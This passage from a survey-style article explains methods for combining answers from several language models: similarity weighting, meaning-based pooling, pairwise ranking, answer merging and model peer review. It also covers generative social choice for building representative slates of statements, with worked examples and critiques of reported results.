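Distances of 3, 5 and 6, for example, imply errors of 1, 2 and 4. With more than three models, Smoothie averages each model's quality scores over all the trios that include it. One version scores each model once for a whole dataset. The other, Smoothie-Local, scores the models separately for each question, using their answers to the other questions most similar to it. On a mixture of reading, trivia and legal tasks with five models of about 7 billion parameters, Smoothie-Local reached 75.0 percent, compared with 73.2 percent for the best single model and 65.4 percent for picking a model at random.

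If the independence assumption fails, the formula can rate wrong models above a correct one. Suppose two models make the same mistake, at a squared distance of 4 from the ideal answer, and a third model is exactly right. The squared distance is 0 between the two wrong answers and 4 between each of them and the right one. The formula then gives the two wrong models an error of 0 and the correct model an error of 4. Guha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the method to dependent errors.

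### Grouping answers by meaning

The other repair is to group answers by meaning and count the answers in each group. *CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) does this for ensembles of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each of K models answers a question ten times, and another language model groups free-text answers by meaning. If $\hat p_k$ is the distribution of model k's answers over the groups, CUSP averages these distributions with equal weights to get the linear pool $\bar p$, then returns an answer from the group with the largest pooled share.

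CUSP can choose a different answer from the one that wins a vote among the models. Suppose two models each give answer A six times and B four times, while a third gives B all ten times. If each model votes for its most frequent answer, A wins by 2 to 1. The pooled shares are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so CUSP chooses B. Like utilities, the shares reflect how strongly each model leans towards an answer, which a single vote leaves out.

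In tests on two sets of science and exam questions, CUSP got 79.3 percent right with ensembles of small models, against 71.9 percent for majority voting and 66.3 percent for the average single model. With commercial models, the figures were 79.7, 74.0 and 71.0 percent. These tests are good evidence for pooling shares instead of votes. They provide little evidence of how well a language model groups free text, because they used fixed-choice questions, where grouping the answers is trivial. In a smaller test with free-form image descriptions, giving a second model the one description CUSP chose worked better than giving it all three models' descriptions, by 15, 1 and 3 percentage points in successive rounds.

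The pool also indicates when to distrust the answer. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the entropy of the pool splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(\hat p_k)+D_{\text{JS}}$$

The first part is the models' average individual uncertainty. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much they conflict. If two models each split their answers evenly between yes and no, the pool has one bit of entropy, all of it from individual uncertainty. If one model always answers yes and the other always answers no, the pool still has one bit of entropy, but all of it comes from conflict. For trios of small models, a normalised version of the pooled entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Neither part can reveal a misconception that all the models share.

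### Comparing answers in pairs

Similarity and grouping both favour answers that several models agree on, so neither can pick out a good answer that only one model found. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) instead trains a model to judge quality directly. Its PairRanker ranks the candidate answers, and its GenFuser writes a new text from the best three.

Earlier rankers scored each answer separately. Jiang and colleagues argued that good models' answers differ too subtly for this, and that even people find it hard to judge quality without a direct comparison. PairRanker, a small model with 400 million parameters, reads the prompt and two candidates together and produces a score for each. The difference between the scores is its confidence that the first candidate is better. In training, the better candidate in each pair was the one that BARTScore, an automatic measure, rated closer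 to a reference answer. Because the order of the candidates can affect the result, the researchers shuffled it during training. The trained ranker picked the same candidate in both orders more than 90 percent of the time.

For N candidates, comparing every pair in both orders takes N(N−1) runs and fills a matrix M, where $M_{ij}$ is the confidence that candidate i is better than candidate j. Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of getting a winner from these comparisons, each of which resembles a known voting rule:

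| Method | How it finds the winner | Similar voting rule | Comparisons for 11 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogits | Adds up each candidate's confidence margins over all the others | Borda count | 110 |
| MaxWins | Counts each candidate's pairwise wins | Copeland's rule | 110 |
| Bubble run | Compares the current leader with the next candidate and keeps the winner | Sequential elimination | 10 |

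MaxLogits gives candidate i the score $\sum_j (M_{ij}-M_{ji})$. This closely resembles the Borda count, where an option's total rises in step with the sum of its head-to-head margins. MaxLogits shares the Borda count's main weakness, which is that it can pass over an option that beats every other. Suppose a beats b by 1, a beats c by 1 and b beats c by 5, with the same margins in either order. MaxWins and the bubble run both choose a, which beats both of the others. MaxLogits gives a 4 points and b 8, so it chooses b because of its large margin over c.

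The bubble run needs only N−1 comparisons, but if the comparisons form a cycle, the result depends on the order in which candidates enter. When a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the last candidate to enter wins. A single ranker makes all the comparisons, so a cycle here comes from inconsistency in its own judgements rather than disagreement among voters.

Jiang and colleagues tested the three methods on summarising news, writing sentences from given words and translating Chinese. All the candidates for a task came from a single model, sampled in different ways. MaxLogits was best on most measures, but the differences between the three were tiny. Translation scores were 20.47 for MaxLogits, 20.36 for the bubble run and 20.30 for MaxWins, against 19.29 with no ranking. Jiang and colleagues call MaxLogits "much better" than MaxWins in the paper's main text, but these scores don't support that.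 For most purposes the bubble run gives nearly the same quality with far fewer comparisons.

The ranker also worked on answers from GPT-3, although none of its training examples came from GPT-3. It improved GPT-3's results by 6.6 percent on summaries, 11.7 percent on translation and 26.5 percent on sentence writing. Always choosing the best of the same candidates would have improved them by 20, 53 and 73 percent, so the ranker achieved between a fifth and just over a third of the possible gain.

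### Merging the best answers

Selection can never do better than the best candidate. GenFuser is meant to get past this limit by generating a new answer from the instruction and PairRanker's top three answers. The researchers made it by fine-tuning Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, to reproduce the reference answer from three good candidates.

To test the whole system, they built MixInstruct, a dataset of 110,000 instructions with reference answers, split into 100,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. Eleven open models answered every instruction. For each test instruction, ChatGPT compared all 55 pairs of answers, and each answer's rank depended on how many comparisons it won. Open Assistant had the best average rank, 3.90, followed by Vicuna (4.13), Alpaca (4.62), Baize (4.86), MOSS (5.09), ChatGLM (5.63), Koala (6.76), Dolly V2 (6.90), MPT (7.19), StableLM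 (8.71) and Flan-T5 (8.81). Vicuna came first more often than any other model, but on only 21 percent of the instructions.

The table compares the two best models with several ways of combining all eleven. SimCLS and SummaReranker are earlier rankers that score answers one at a time. BERTScore measures similarity to the reference answer.

| Source of the answer | Average rank (lower is better) | In the top three | BERTScore |
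|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 3.90 | 52.0% | 74.7 |
| Vicuna | 4.13 | 52.9% | 69.6 |
| Random choice | 6.14 | 29.1% | 66.4 |
| SummaReranker | 3.66 | 57.5% | 71.6 |
| SimCLS | 3.50 | 60.7% | 73.1 |
| PairRanker | 3.20 | 65.1% | 73.0 |
| PairRanker and GenFuser | 3.01 | 68.6% | 79.1 |

Most of the improvement in rank came from choosing, and merging added a little more. Merging mattered more when answers were compared with Open Assistant's. The answers PairRanker chose were at least as good as Open Assistant's on 57.8 percent of instructions, which is worse than Vicuna alone (64.8 percent), while the merged answers were at least as good on 77.7 percent.

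GenFuser's advantage may not come entirely from merging. It was trained on MixInstruct reference answers from the same sources as those in the test, while the eleven models were not trained on MixInstruct. Most of those references came from ChatGPT or GPT-4, and ChatGPT was also the judge. There was no human evaluation. Smoothie, which uses no reference answers, later identified the best of the eleven models but used it for every instruction, which gave an average rank of 3.91.

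All eleven models are obsolete. LLM-Blender needed 100,000 examples to train its ranker and fuser, whereas later systems prompt general-purpose language models to rank and fuse answers.

### Mixture-of-Agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, dropped the ranking step and merged all the answers. In the first layer of their system, several models called proposers answer the prompt independently. Each model in the next layer receives the prompt, all of these answers, and an instruction to combine them into one better answer, bearing in mind that some may be biased or wrong. In the last layer, a single aggregator writes the final text. The standard version uses six open models in three layers and takes thirteen model runs per prompt.

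On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, a judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4. After an adjustment for answer length, Mixture-of-Agents won 65.1 percent of these comparisons, GPT-4o won 57.5 percent, and Qwen1.5-110B, the aggregator in Mixture-of-Agents, won 43.9 percent on its own. Without the adjustment, WizardLM, one of the six proposers, won 62.3 percent on its own, more than the full system's 59.8 percent. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

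Having the aggregator write a new answer from the six proposals worked significantly better than having it pick one of them. A model that was good at proposing or aggregating was not necessarily good at the other role. With two layers, the system won 63.8 percent of comparisons when WizardLM supplied the proposals, but only 52.9 percent when WizardLM was the aggregator. The system also won more often with proposals from six different models (61.3 percent) than with six samples from one model (56.7 percent), although *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) questions whether mixing different models helps.

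The layers add delay as well as cost, because the user sees nothing until the last layer starts writing. Wang and colleagues suggest fewer layers, since the first round of merging brings the largest improvement. Their two-layer version won 59.3 percent of comparisons for about the same price as GPT-4o.

### What merging does to a vote

Merging loses the voting rule's guarantees, such as electing a Condorcet winner, if there is one, under the Schulze rule. The merged text was not on the ballot, so we can't tell from the votes how it would have ranked. Suppose one popular draft closes a street to cars and adds a bus route, and another keeps the street open and charges a toll. A merged text might close the street without adding the bus route, and every resident could like that less than either draft.

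The aggregator also has more power than any voter, since it selects which points to keep. Wang and colleagues examined one example, about a pop song, in which the final text drew heavily on the aggregator's own earlier answer but also included key points from two other models.

This is a minor worry for a maths problem, which has an answer key, but a serious one for a group statement. Putting the merged text on a new ballot with its source drafts is a sensible precaution, because the guarantee then applies to the longer list. In the Habermas Machine, group members similarly choose between the revised statement and the first winner.

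### Peer review among models

More recent work has returned to choosing an existing answer, with language models as judges. Chen and colleagues published one such system in December 2025 and later revised it. Four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answer a question, and then each model scores all four answers, including its own. The system picks the answer with the highest average score.

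The main difficulty is getting usable scores. A model that sees one answer at a time tends to give every answer the same score, and a model that sees several tends to favour the first or the last. Chen and colleagues therefore shuffle the answers and show them to each judging model in overlapping groups of three, each group once forwards and once backwards. Every answer gets six scores from each judging model, and the system averages them. In a test with 200 questions from each of four datasets, this raised average accuracy from 59.7 to 66.8 percent.

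Averaging gives more influence to judges that use extreme scores. The Habermas Machine's designers used rankings for this reason, and other researchers have since had language models cast ranked ballots. Chen and colleagues instead correct the scores statistically. Their method estimates how likely each judge is to report each score given each possible true score. It then uses these probabilities to re-estimate the true scores and repeats both steps until the estimates settle, so a judge that gives everything a 4 has little effect.

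The four datasets covered trivia, two levels of mathematics and instruction following. Simple averaging scored 67.4 percent overall and the corrected version 67.8. Smoothie's dataset-wide version scored 60.5 and Agent-Forest 60.1, both below Qwen2.5, the best single model, at 62.7. Much of peer review's lead over Qwen2.5 comes from trivia, where that model is weak. Using the best model for each dataset would have scored 65.9, but identifying those models requires an answer key. Peer review scores about 1.5 points higher without one.

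Scoring takes a lot of computation. Showing the answers in threes took an average of 16.2 hours of GPU time per judge and dataset, compared with 3.8 hours for scoring them one at a time. On GSM8K, using all four judges took 58 hours, compared with 105 for a debate in which the models revise their answers over two rounds. A single judge can provide most of the benefit. With Llama 3.1 8B as the only judge, average accuracy was 66.4 percent, one point lower than with all four, and scoring took about a quarter of the computation.

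## Generative social choice: representative sets of statements, from 2023

Since 2023, researchers have worked on slates as an alternative to a single group statement. A slate is a short list of statements that each express the view of one part of the population and may contradict one another. A single statement works when a group can agree on something substantive, but otherwise it is either vague or leaves some people out.

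On online platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants already write short statements and vote on each other's, and the platform highlights a few that capture the main views. One difficulty, identified in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), is that each participant votes on only a small fraction of the statements. The platform also can't highlight a statement that nobody wrote. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a language model to write new statements and to predict what each participant would think of them.

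### Proofs first, then tests

Theorists can prove that a voting rule has certain properties, but nobody can prove much about what a language model will write. Fish and colleagues therefore first assume that a model answers certain precisely defined queries perfectly, and prove what a process built on those answers guarantees. They then measure how close a real model comes to perfect answers. The proofs stay valid as models improve, and researchers can repeat the tests on each new model. The Habermas Machine has no comparable proofs. The Schulze rule's guarantees cover only the drafts on the ballot, so they don't rule out a much better draft that the model never wrote.

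The framework uses two kinds of query. Let $\mathcal U$ be the set of all possible statements on the topic, and let $u_i(\alpha)$ be person i's utility for statement α. A discriminative query returns one person's utility for one statement:

$$\text{Disc}(i,\alpha)=u_i(\alpha)$$

A generative query takes a set of people S and a number r, and returns a new statement:

$$\text{Gen}(S,r)=\arg\max_{\alpha\in\mathcal U}\ \text{max}_{(r)}\{u_i(\alpha): i\in S\}$$

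Here $\text{max}_{(r)}$ is the r-th highest value in the set. If five people have utilities of 6, 6, 5, 2 and 0 for a statement, a query with r = 3 scores it at 5, the third-highest value, however low the last two utilities are.

The number r controls how broad the statement's appeal has to be. At r = |S|, the r-th highest utility is the lowest one, so the query maximises egalitarian welfare by returning the statement that leaves the least satisfied person in S as well off as possible. At r = 1, it returns a statement that suits one person as well as possible, even if everyone else rejects it. For values in between, it looks for a statement that some r people like, without specifying which people.

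### Balanced justified representation

If a slate has k statements and the population has n people, a group of n/k people can reasonably claim one statement. Fish and colleagues turn this idea into a condition called balanced justified representation. A slate satisfies it if there is a way to assign every person to one statement on the slate, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), such that no group S, statement α and threshold θ meet all of these conditions:

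- S has at least n/k members.
- Every member of S has a utility of at least θ for α.
- Every member of S has a utility below θ for the statement they are assigned to.

The statement α can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has written yet.

Suppose six residents need a slate of two statements about a street, and only three statements are possible:

| | Ann | Bob | Cal | Dee | Eve | Fay |
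|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a:** close it to cars | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **b:** keep it open and charge a toll | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **c:** consult residents before deciding | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Any three people can claim a statement. The slate of a and c fails because Dee, Eve and Fay each get at most 3 from either statement, while b would give each of them at least 4. The slate of a and b passes if Ann, Bob and Cal are assigned to a and the others to b.

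Requiring each statement to represent an equal number of people prevents a large group from getting too little of the slate. Suppose instead that the slate has three statements, four residents want the street closed and two want it open. Without the balance requirement, a slate with one statement for closing the street and two for keeping it open would be acceptable, because everyone would like at least one statement. With the requirement, each statement represents two people, so two of the four residents who want the street closed must be assigned to a statement they reject, and two people are enough to object.

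The condition is weak in two ways. In the table, two people with a distinctive view aren't guaranteed a statement, however strongly they hold it, because a group needs at least three members. The condition also counts a group as represented once one member rates their assigned statement at or above the threshold. If Dee rated a fourth statement, d, at 4 and everyone else rated it 0, the slate of a and d would pass with Dee, Eve and Fay assigned to d, even though all three would prefer b. At a threshold of 4, Dee is already satisfied, and at a threshold of 5, Fay doesn't rate b highly enough to join the objection.

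Fish and colleagues show that sometimes no slate can meet a natural stronger condition, which forbids any case in which n/k people all prefer another statement. In their example, three people's preferences over three statements form a cycle, much like Condorcet's, and another three people have a separate cycle. Any slate of three statements includes at most one from one of the cycles. Two of the three people in that cycle would then both prefer another statement, which violates the condition because n/k is 2 here.

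Many existing conditions of this kind assume that people add up their utilities for every statement on a slate. Fish and colleagues reject that assumption because it can favour vague statements. Suppose two people each have a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and there are two bland statements that both rate 2. Adding up the ratings gives each person 4 from the bland pair and 3 from the specific pair. Balanced justified representation selects the specific pair, in which each person has one statement that describes their view well.

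### The greedy process

Fish and colleagues build a slate one statement at a time:

1. Put everyone in a pool.
2. Use a generative query, with r equal to n/k rounded up, to find the statement with the highest r-th utility in the pool.
3. Add that statement to the slate.
4. Use discriminative queries to find the n/k people in the pool who like it most. Assign them to it and remove them from the pool.
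5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the slate has k statements.

In the street example, r is 3. The third-highest utility is 5 for a, 4 for b and 3 for c, so the process adds a and removes Ann, Bob and Cal. Among the remaining three people, the third-highest utility is 0 for a, 4 for b and 3 for c, so it adds b. For 100 people and five statements, the process needs only five generative queries and 300 discriminative ones.

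To prove that the slate always satisfies the condition, suppose a group of at least n/k people all have a utility of at least θ for some statement α. Consider the first round in which the process removed one of them. The whole group was still in the pool at the start of that round, so the r-th highest utility for α was at least θ. The generative query returned the statement with the greatest r-th highest utility, so that utility was also at least θ. The process then removed the people who liked this statement most, so each of them has a utility of at least θ for it. At least one of them belongs to the group, so the group has no valid objection.

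Removing satisfied people stops a majority from determining every statement, but the last statement then has to cover whoever is left. If those people have little in common, the best statement for them could be a weak compromise. The condition protects them only if there is a statement they all like.

### How many people a query must cover

The prompt for a generative query has to describe every person in S, which can take hundreds of tokens per person. Even a model that can accept a long prompt may not use all of it well. Fish and colleagues prove that showing the model only a few people at a time, which would shorten the prompts, can't work in general.

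Suppose a process must choose five statements for 100 people, using queries that each cover at most 16 people. Everyone likes one popular statement, and every set of up to 16 people also has a niche statement that only they like. A query about any such set can correctly return its niche statement, since those people like it as much as the popular one. The process may therefore never find the popular statement, however many queries it makes. Five niche statements satisfy at most 80 people. The other 20 all like the popular statement but nothing on the slate, so they have a valid objection.

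Queries that cover 20 people, or n/k, are large enough in principle, because a program could try every possible set of 20, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ such sets. Larger queries don't necessarily bring the number down to a practical level. Even if each query covers an eighth of the population, a process needs at least $\frac{2}{k}e^{n/(12k)}$ queries to guarantee representation. With 10,000 people and ten statements, that is about 3 × 10³⁵ queries of 1,250 people each.

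These proofs depend on an implausible supply of niche statements. If opinions lie on a line from left to right, for instance, no statement should appeal to people at both ends but not to those in the middle. Fish and colleagues measure how complicated preferences can be with the VC dimension, a concept from machine learning theory. It is the size of the largest group of people in which every subset has a statement that its members, and no one else in the group, like above some threshold. When people and statements are points on a line and people prefer nearby statements, the VC dimension is 2. In three-dimensional space it is 4.

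If the VC dimension d is finite, random sampling works. In each round, the process draws a random sample of the population, ignores anyone it has already removed, and writes a statement for the rest of the sample. It then uses discriminative queries, which cover one person each, to find that statement's supporters in the whole pool. With a permitted failure probability of δ, the required sample size is on the order of

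$$k^4\left(d+\log\frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

The required sample size doesn't depend on n, so in principle the same prompt length could work for a town or a country. But the sample sizes in the proof are far too large to be practical. For five statements, three-dimensional opinions and a 5 percent chance of failure, the sample is about 86,000 people multiplied by an unspecified constant. This bound covers the worst case, and much smaller samples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

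### Writing the statements with GPT-4o

For the second part of the framework, Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now far behind the best. In their discriminative query, the model uses a person's survey answers to predict how that person would rate a statement from 0 to 6. The model ordered pairs of ratings correctly 87 percent of the time.

The generative query was harder. When the researchers asked for the whole task in one prompt, r had little effect on the model's output. The model could write a statement for a given group but was poor at finding people who might agree, so the researchers used a conventional clustering program for that step. GPT-4o first rates how well each person's views match 50 short opinions taken from the survey, which places everyone in a 50-dimensional space. The program then finds groups of people who are close together, and GPT-4o writes a statement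 for each group that is meant to satisfy the group's least satisfied member.

In each round, the system produces several candidates from groups of different sizes. Some groups have n/k members and others have only five or ten, because smaller groups tend to agree on more specific statements. Unused statements from earlier rounds remain candidates. The discriminative query scores every candidate, and the system selects the one with the highest r-th utility. The model never has to process information about more than 20 people at once, but the guarantee no longer holds, because the best possible statement may not be among the candidates.

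Fish and colleagues tested the writing step on 1,000 random groups of four survey participants, comparing GPT-4o's statements with the participants' own. They scored each statement by the lowest rating that any member of the group was predicted to give it. A single GPT-4o statement beat all four human statements 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. The best of four GPT-4o statements beat them 79 percent of the time, though chance would give 50 percent.

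In another test, the researchers drew 50 random sets of 80 people and looked for a statement that at least 20 of them would rate highly, as in the second round of the greedy process. A single attempt came close to the maximum rating about half the time, and the best of four attempts almost always did. The participants never saw these statements. GPT-4o both wrote them and predicted their ratings, so the tests could miss a bias that affects both tasks.

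### The abortion pilot

For the pilot, Fish and colleagues recruited 100 US residents in August 2024, matching the sample to the population by gender and 2020 vote. The participants answered four open questions about abortion, summarised their position in three sentences, and rated five example statements. The greedy process then used their answers to produce a slate of five statements.

Three of the five statements take nearly the same position, that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. One says that abortion should be illegal in most cases. The last opposes abortion as a form of birth control but would allow it if the mother's life is in danger, or early in a pregnancy caused by rape or incest. The proportions look about right, since 63 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that abortion should be legal in all or most cases. About eight participants preferred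 an example statement that would allow abortion only in the first trimester. No statement on the slate takes that position, and eight people are too few to be entitled to one of the five statements.

A fresh sample of 100 people rated the slate on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally", according to how well each statement captured their view. They also rated five statements that GPT-4o had written in a single step after reading all the original answers. For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement:

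| Rating of assigned statement | Greedy process | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |

In the main result, 84 of the 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. That figure depends on how people were matched to statements. The researchers assigned people to statements themselves after collecting the ratings, choosing the equal-sized blocs that gave the highest average rating.

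Equal blocs make the test harder, because some people can't be assigned their favourite statement. At least 84 people must therefore have rated some statement on the slate "excellently" or better. Because the blocs are equal, the figure also depends on how many statements take each side. If four of the five statements had opposed abortion, many supporters of legal abortion would have been assigned a statement they reject, even if they loved the fifth.

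Using the same ratings to assign people and to score the result has the opposite effect, because ratings vary somewhat by chance and the assignment favors the high ones. A supporter of legal abortion rated three nearly identical statements, and one unusually generous rating could determine which statement that person was assigned to. The 84 percent is therefore an optimistic estimate of how people would rate a statement the system had chosen for them in advance.

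The comparison with the single prompt matters more than the headline result, and it is much closer. The single prompt satisfied 78 people to the same standard, so most of the success doesn't depend on the greedy process. The prompt included an instruction to give five different beliefs, but not to represent them in proportion to their popularity. Only two of the resulting statements clearly favour broad legality, although about 60 percent of people hold that view. Adding an instruction about proportions might have closed some of the gap.

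Fish and colleagues also looked for violations of balanced justified representation, using each slate's statements as possible objections to the other slate. A valid objection needs 20 people. The largest group sharing an objection had five people for the greedy slate and nine for the single-prompt slate. This is encouraging for both slates, but each was tested against only five alternatives, and the condition covers every possible statement.

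An earlier version of the paper describes a different pilot, on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, in which 93 of 100 people said they felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented. The two pilots used different rating labels, so their figures aren't comparable.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on the model's predictions. Participants would vote on the finished slate together with statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a large enough group a valid objection. Bad predictions could then waste everyone's time, but they couldn't lead the organisers to adopt a slate less representative, by this standard, than one chosen from the participants' own statements.

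### Word budgets and imperfect queries

A slate fixed at five statements may be too small for a varied population, and a model can make it look more representative by writing longer statements. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, limit the total number of words instead. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. If nine-tenths of the people hold one view, statements expressing it should take up nine-tenths of the slate.

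Their generative query instead takes a utility level and a word limit, and returns the statement that the most people in the pool like at that level. The process starts at the highest level and tries various word limits. If a statement has as many supporters as its length requires, the process adds it to the slate and removes that many of its supporters from the pool. When no statement has enough support, the process moves down a level.

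This change allows Boehmer and colleagues to prove a guarantee for queries that make mistakes. They consider four kinds of error:

| Error | Meaning | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| β | A predicted utility is wrong by up to β | Allows a loss of 2β in utility |
| δ | People like the new statement up to δ less than the query required | Allows a further loss of δ |
| γ | The new statement has only a fraction γ of the supporters it could have had | Groups must be 1/γ times as large |
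| μ | The model in effect searches only statements up to a fraction μ of the word limit | Groups must be 1/μ times as large |

They included μ because GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed. With these errors combined, a group is guaranteed representation only if it is 1/(γμ) times the normal size, and even then its members may fall short of the threshold by 2β + δ. The process can be run without knowing how large the errors are.

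Suppose utilities run from 1 to 6, β and δ are both 1, and γ and μ are both 0.8. A group then has to be 1.56 times the normal size for the guarantee to apply. If its members share a statement that they would all rate 6, the guarantee only ensures that at least one of them gets a statement they rate 3 or higher. If β rises to 2, the permitted loss is 5 points, the full width of the scale, so any statement would satisfy the guarantee. Since β is the largest error for any person and statement, a model that is accurate on average can still have a large β.

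Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process using such queries can guarantee a utility loss below 2β + δ, and that the required group size can't be much smaller. Substantially improving these guarantees therefore requires more accurate queries or assumptions that rule out the worst errors.

In simulations with random errors, the slates were much better than the theoretical worst case. The researchers created 100 artificial populations of 60 people with opinions on five issues, so they could compute perfect answers to the queries and then add errors. With perfect answers, the most thorough version of the process and a faster one never violated the condition, but a version that only used statements covering all five issues violated it in 31 populations. With β and δ at 1 and γ and μ at 0.85, the most thorough version produced a violation in 45 populations, the faster one in 65 and the third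 in 98. With β and δ at 2 and γ and μ at 0.7, nearly every slate from all three versions violated the exact condition, but by less than the theory allows.

### PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues built a practical version called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which also uses GPT-4o. PROSE needs only some text from each person and a word budget, whereas Fish and colleagues needed a detailed survey. GPT-4o tended to give high ratings to short, generic statements, so PROSE has it rate separately how far the person would agree with a statement and how many of the person's specific points the statement includes. PROSE then subtracts up to one point for missing detail.

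The researchers tested PROSE on four datasets. Three contained 80 patient reviews each, two about a birth control pill and one about a weight-loss drug, and each had a budget of 160 words. They selected reviews with a spread of ratings because most of the original reviews were too similar. For example, more than 70 percent of the weight-loss reviewers had rated the drug 9 or 10 out of 10. The fourth dataset contained comments by 41 people from a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and had a budget of 164 words.

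They compared PROSE with four simpler methods. The first was a single prompt asking GPT-4o for a proportional slate, and the second was the same but without anyone's opinions. The third divided people into clusters and generated one statement for each cluster. The fourth was PROSE with five statements of any length, which is closest to the original approach of Fish and colleagues. In a separate prompt, GPT-4o reasoned and then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how well each person's assigned statement captured their view. The table gives the average score, followed by the share of 100 alternative statements that gave some group a valid objection to the slate.

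| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Weight loss | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42; 19% | 3.87; 14% | 3.39; 10% | 3.54; 5% |
| PROSE with five statements | 3.05; 31% | 3.11; 34% | 3.20; 20% | 2.76; 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14; 30% | 3.28; 23% | 3.02; 17% | 2.79; 37% |
| Single prompt | 2.76; 65% | 3.10; 36% | 2.75; 39% | 3.06; 13% |
| Single prompt without opinions | 2.58; 68% | 2.77; 41% | 3.15; 19% | 2.54; 32% |

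PROSE came first on both measures in all four datasets. Its lead in average score was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and both exceptions were on the weight-loss reviews. The version with five statements did worse even though its slates were two to three times as long, which suggests that five statements were too few to cover the range of views.

Nobody who wrote the reviews or comments rated the slates, so all these scores are GPT-4o's estimates. The researchers gave the two single-prompt methods an advantage by using the final scores to assign people to those methods' statements. But the count of objections may favour PROSE, because the alternative statements all came from PROSE's runs.

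The slates are less impressive than their scores. Six of the 19 statements in the Bowling Green slate are about traffic. One birth control slate ends with the one-word statement "Disappointing." and includes both the claim that the pill "works well after initial side effects settle down" and the claim that it "works well after initial side effects subside".

Boehmer and colleagues explain how this happens. At a high utility level, a detailed statement may fall just short of the support it needs, while a shorter one gets enough support, including from a few of the same people, and is added to the slate. At the next level down, the detailed statement would have had enough support, but some of its supporters have already left the pool. Another short statement is added instead, and the pattern repeats. Each person ends up with a statement that fits them fairly well, but a reader has to work out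 which fragments on the list belong together.

### Choosing which simulated people to ask

PROSE took between 31 and 65 minutes per slate, which is acceptable for a report on a public consultation but too slow for a chatbot that has to answer a political question in seconds. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoid generative queries for this reason in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*. They study systems in which a language model imitates many individuals, and a chatbot consults a few of these simulated people before it answers. The difficulty is choosing, say, ten out of a thousand so that their answers represent everyone's.

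A small model predicts where each simulated person's answer would lie in a space in which people with similar views are close together. Every person starts with a budget of 1, and circles grow around all the predicted answers at the same speed. When the people inside a circle have a combined budget of n/k, the program selects that answer and deducts a total of n/k from their budgets. The large model writes out the answers only after the program has selected all k. As in the greedy process, people whose budgets have been used for one answer have less influence over the rest. But the guarantee is different, because a group large enough for three places is entitled to three answers near its members' views, not just one.

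Kraiczy and colleagues also prove that the pool of simulated people can be much smaller than the population. If preferences fit their geometric model, the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the population. For 8 billion people, ten answers and a 5 percent chance of failure, their formula gives a sample of about 16,000 people if the share of the population a group needs to be sure of a claim rises from 10 percent to 13 percent. The paper reports roughly 9,000, which corresponds to a rise to 14 percent. The group's answers may also be further from its members' views than in the exact version.

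They tested the method on political questions, with simulations of 310 Remesh participants, and on requests for personal advice, with simulations of Reddit users. For every slate size from three to ten, it met their representation condition on more questions than random selection or a standard clustering method. Its success rate fell as the slate grew, probably because a larger slate has to represent smaller groups, where a few wrong predictions matter more. The tests measured how well the selected answers represented the simulated people, not the real people they were based on.

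## Ranked ballots cast by language models, from 2024

Group statements and slates depend on predictions of what people would prefer. Since 2024, researchers have also had language models cast ranked ballots of their own, mostly to find the right answer to a question. Nearly all of these experiments use multiple-choice questions or answers of a few words, so every voter can rank a short list and researchers can use an answer key to see which voting rule did best. These experiments provide little evidence about ranking several long drafts.

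### A survey of 52 systems

In 2024 few developers were using ranked ballots. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveys 52 systems in which several agents, each a language model with a role in a larger program, work together. In 23 of them, one agent (or, in one case, a small group) makes the final decision, usually under a title such as judge or leader. Another 13 use plurality, defined broadly to include five systems that seek consensus. One adds up utilities, and the other 15 make no collective decision or have no specified method for making one.

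Zhao and colleagues argue that a system with a single deciding agent fails whenever that agent does, and that plurality voting ignores voters' preferences below their first choice. They built GEDI (General Electoral Decision-making Interface), a module that collects ranked ballots from agents and applies any of several voting rules.

### The rules in GEDI

In the main experiments, ten copies of the same model each rank all the answers to a multiple-choice question. Each copy receives five worked examples but not the other copies' ballots. GEDI combines the ballots into a collective ranking, which counts as correct if the right answer comes first.

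Besides plurality, the Borda count and instant-runoff voting, the researchers tested these methods:

- **Bucklin voting** counts first places. If no answer has a majority, it adds second places, then third places, until one does.
- **Minimax** compares the answers head to head and picks the one whose worst defeat is smallest.
- **Ranked pairs** goes through the head-to-head victories from the largest to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. The winner is the answer that beats all the others in the resulting order.
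- **Range voting** has each agent give every answer a score, and the highest total wins.
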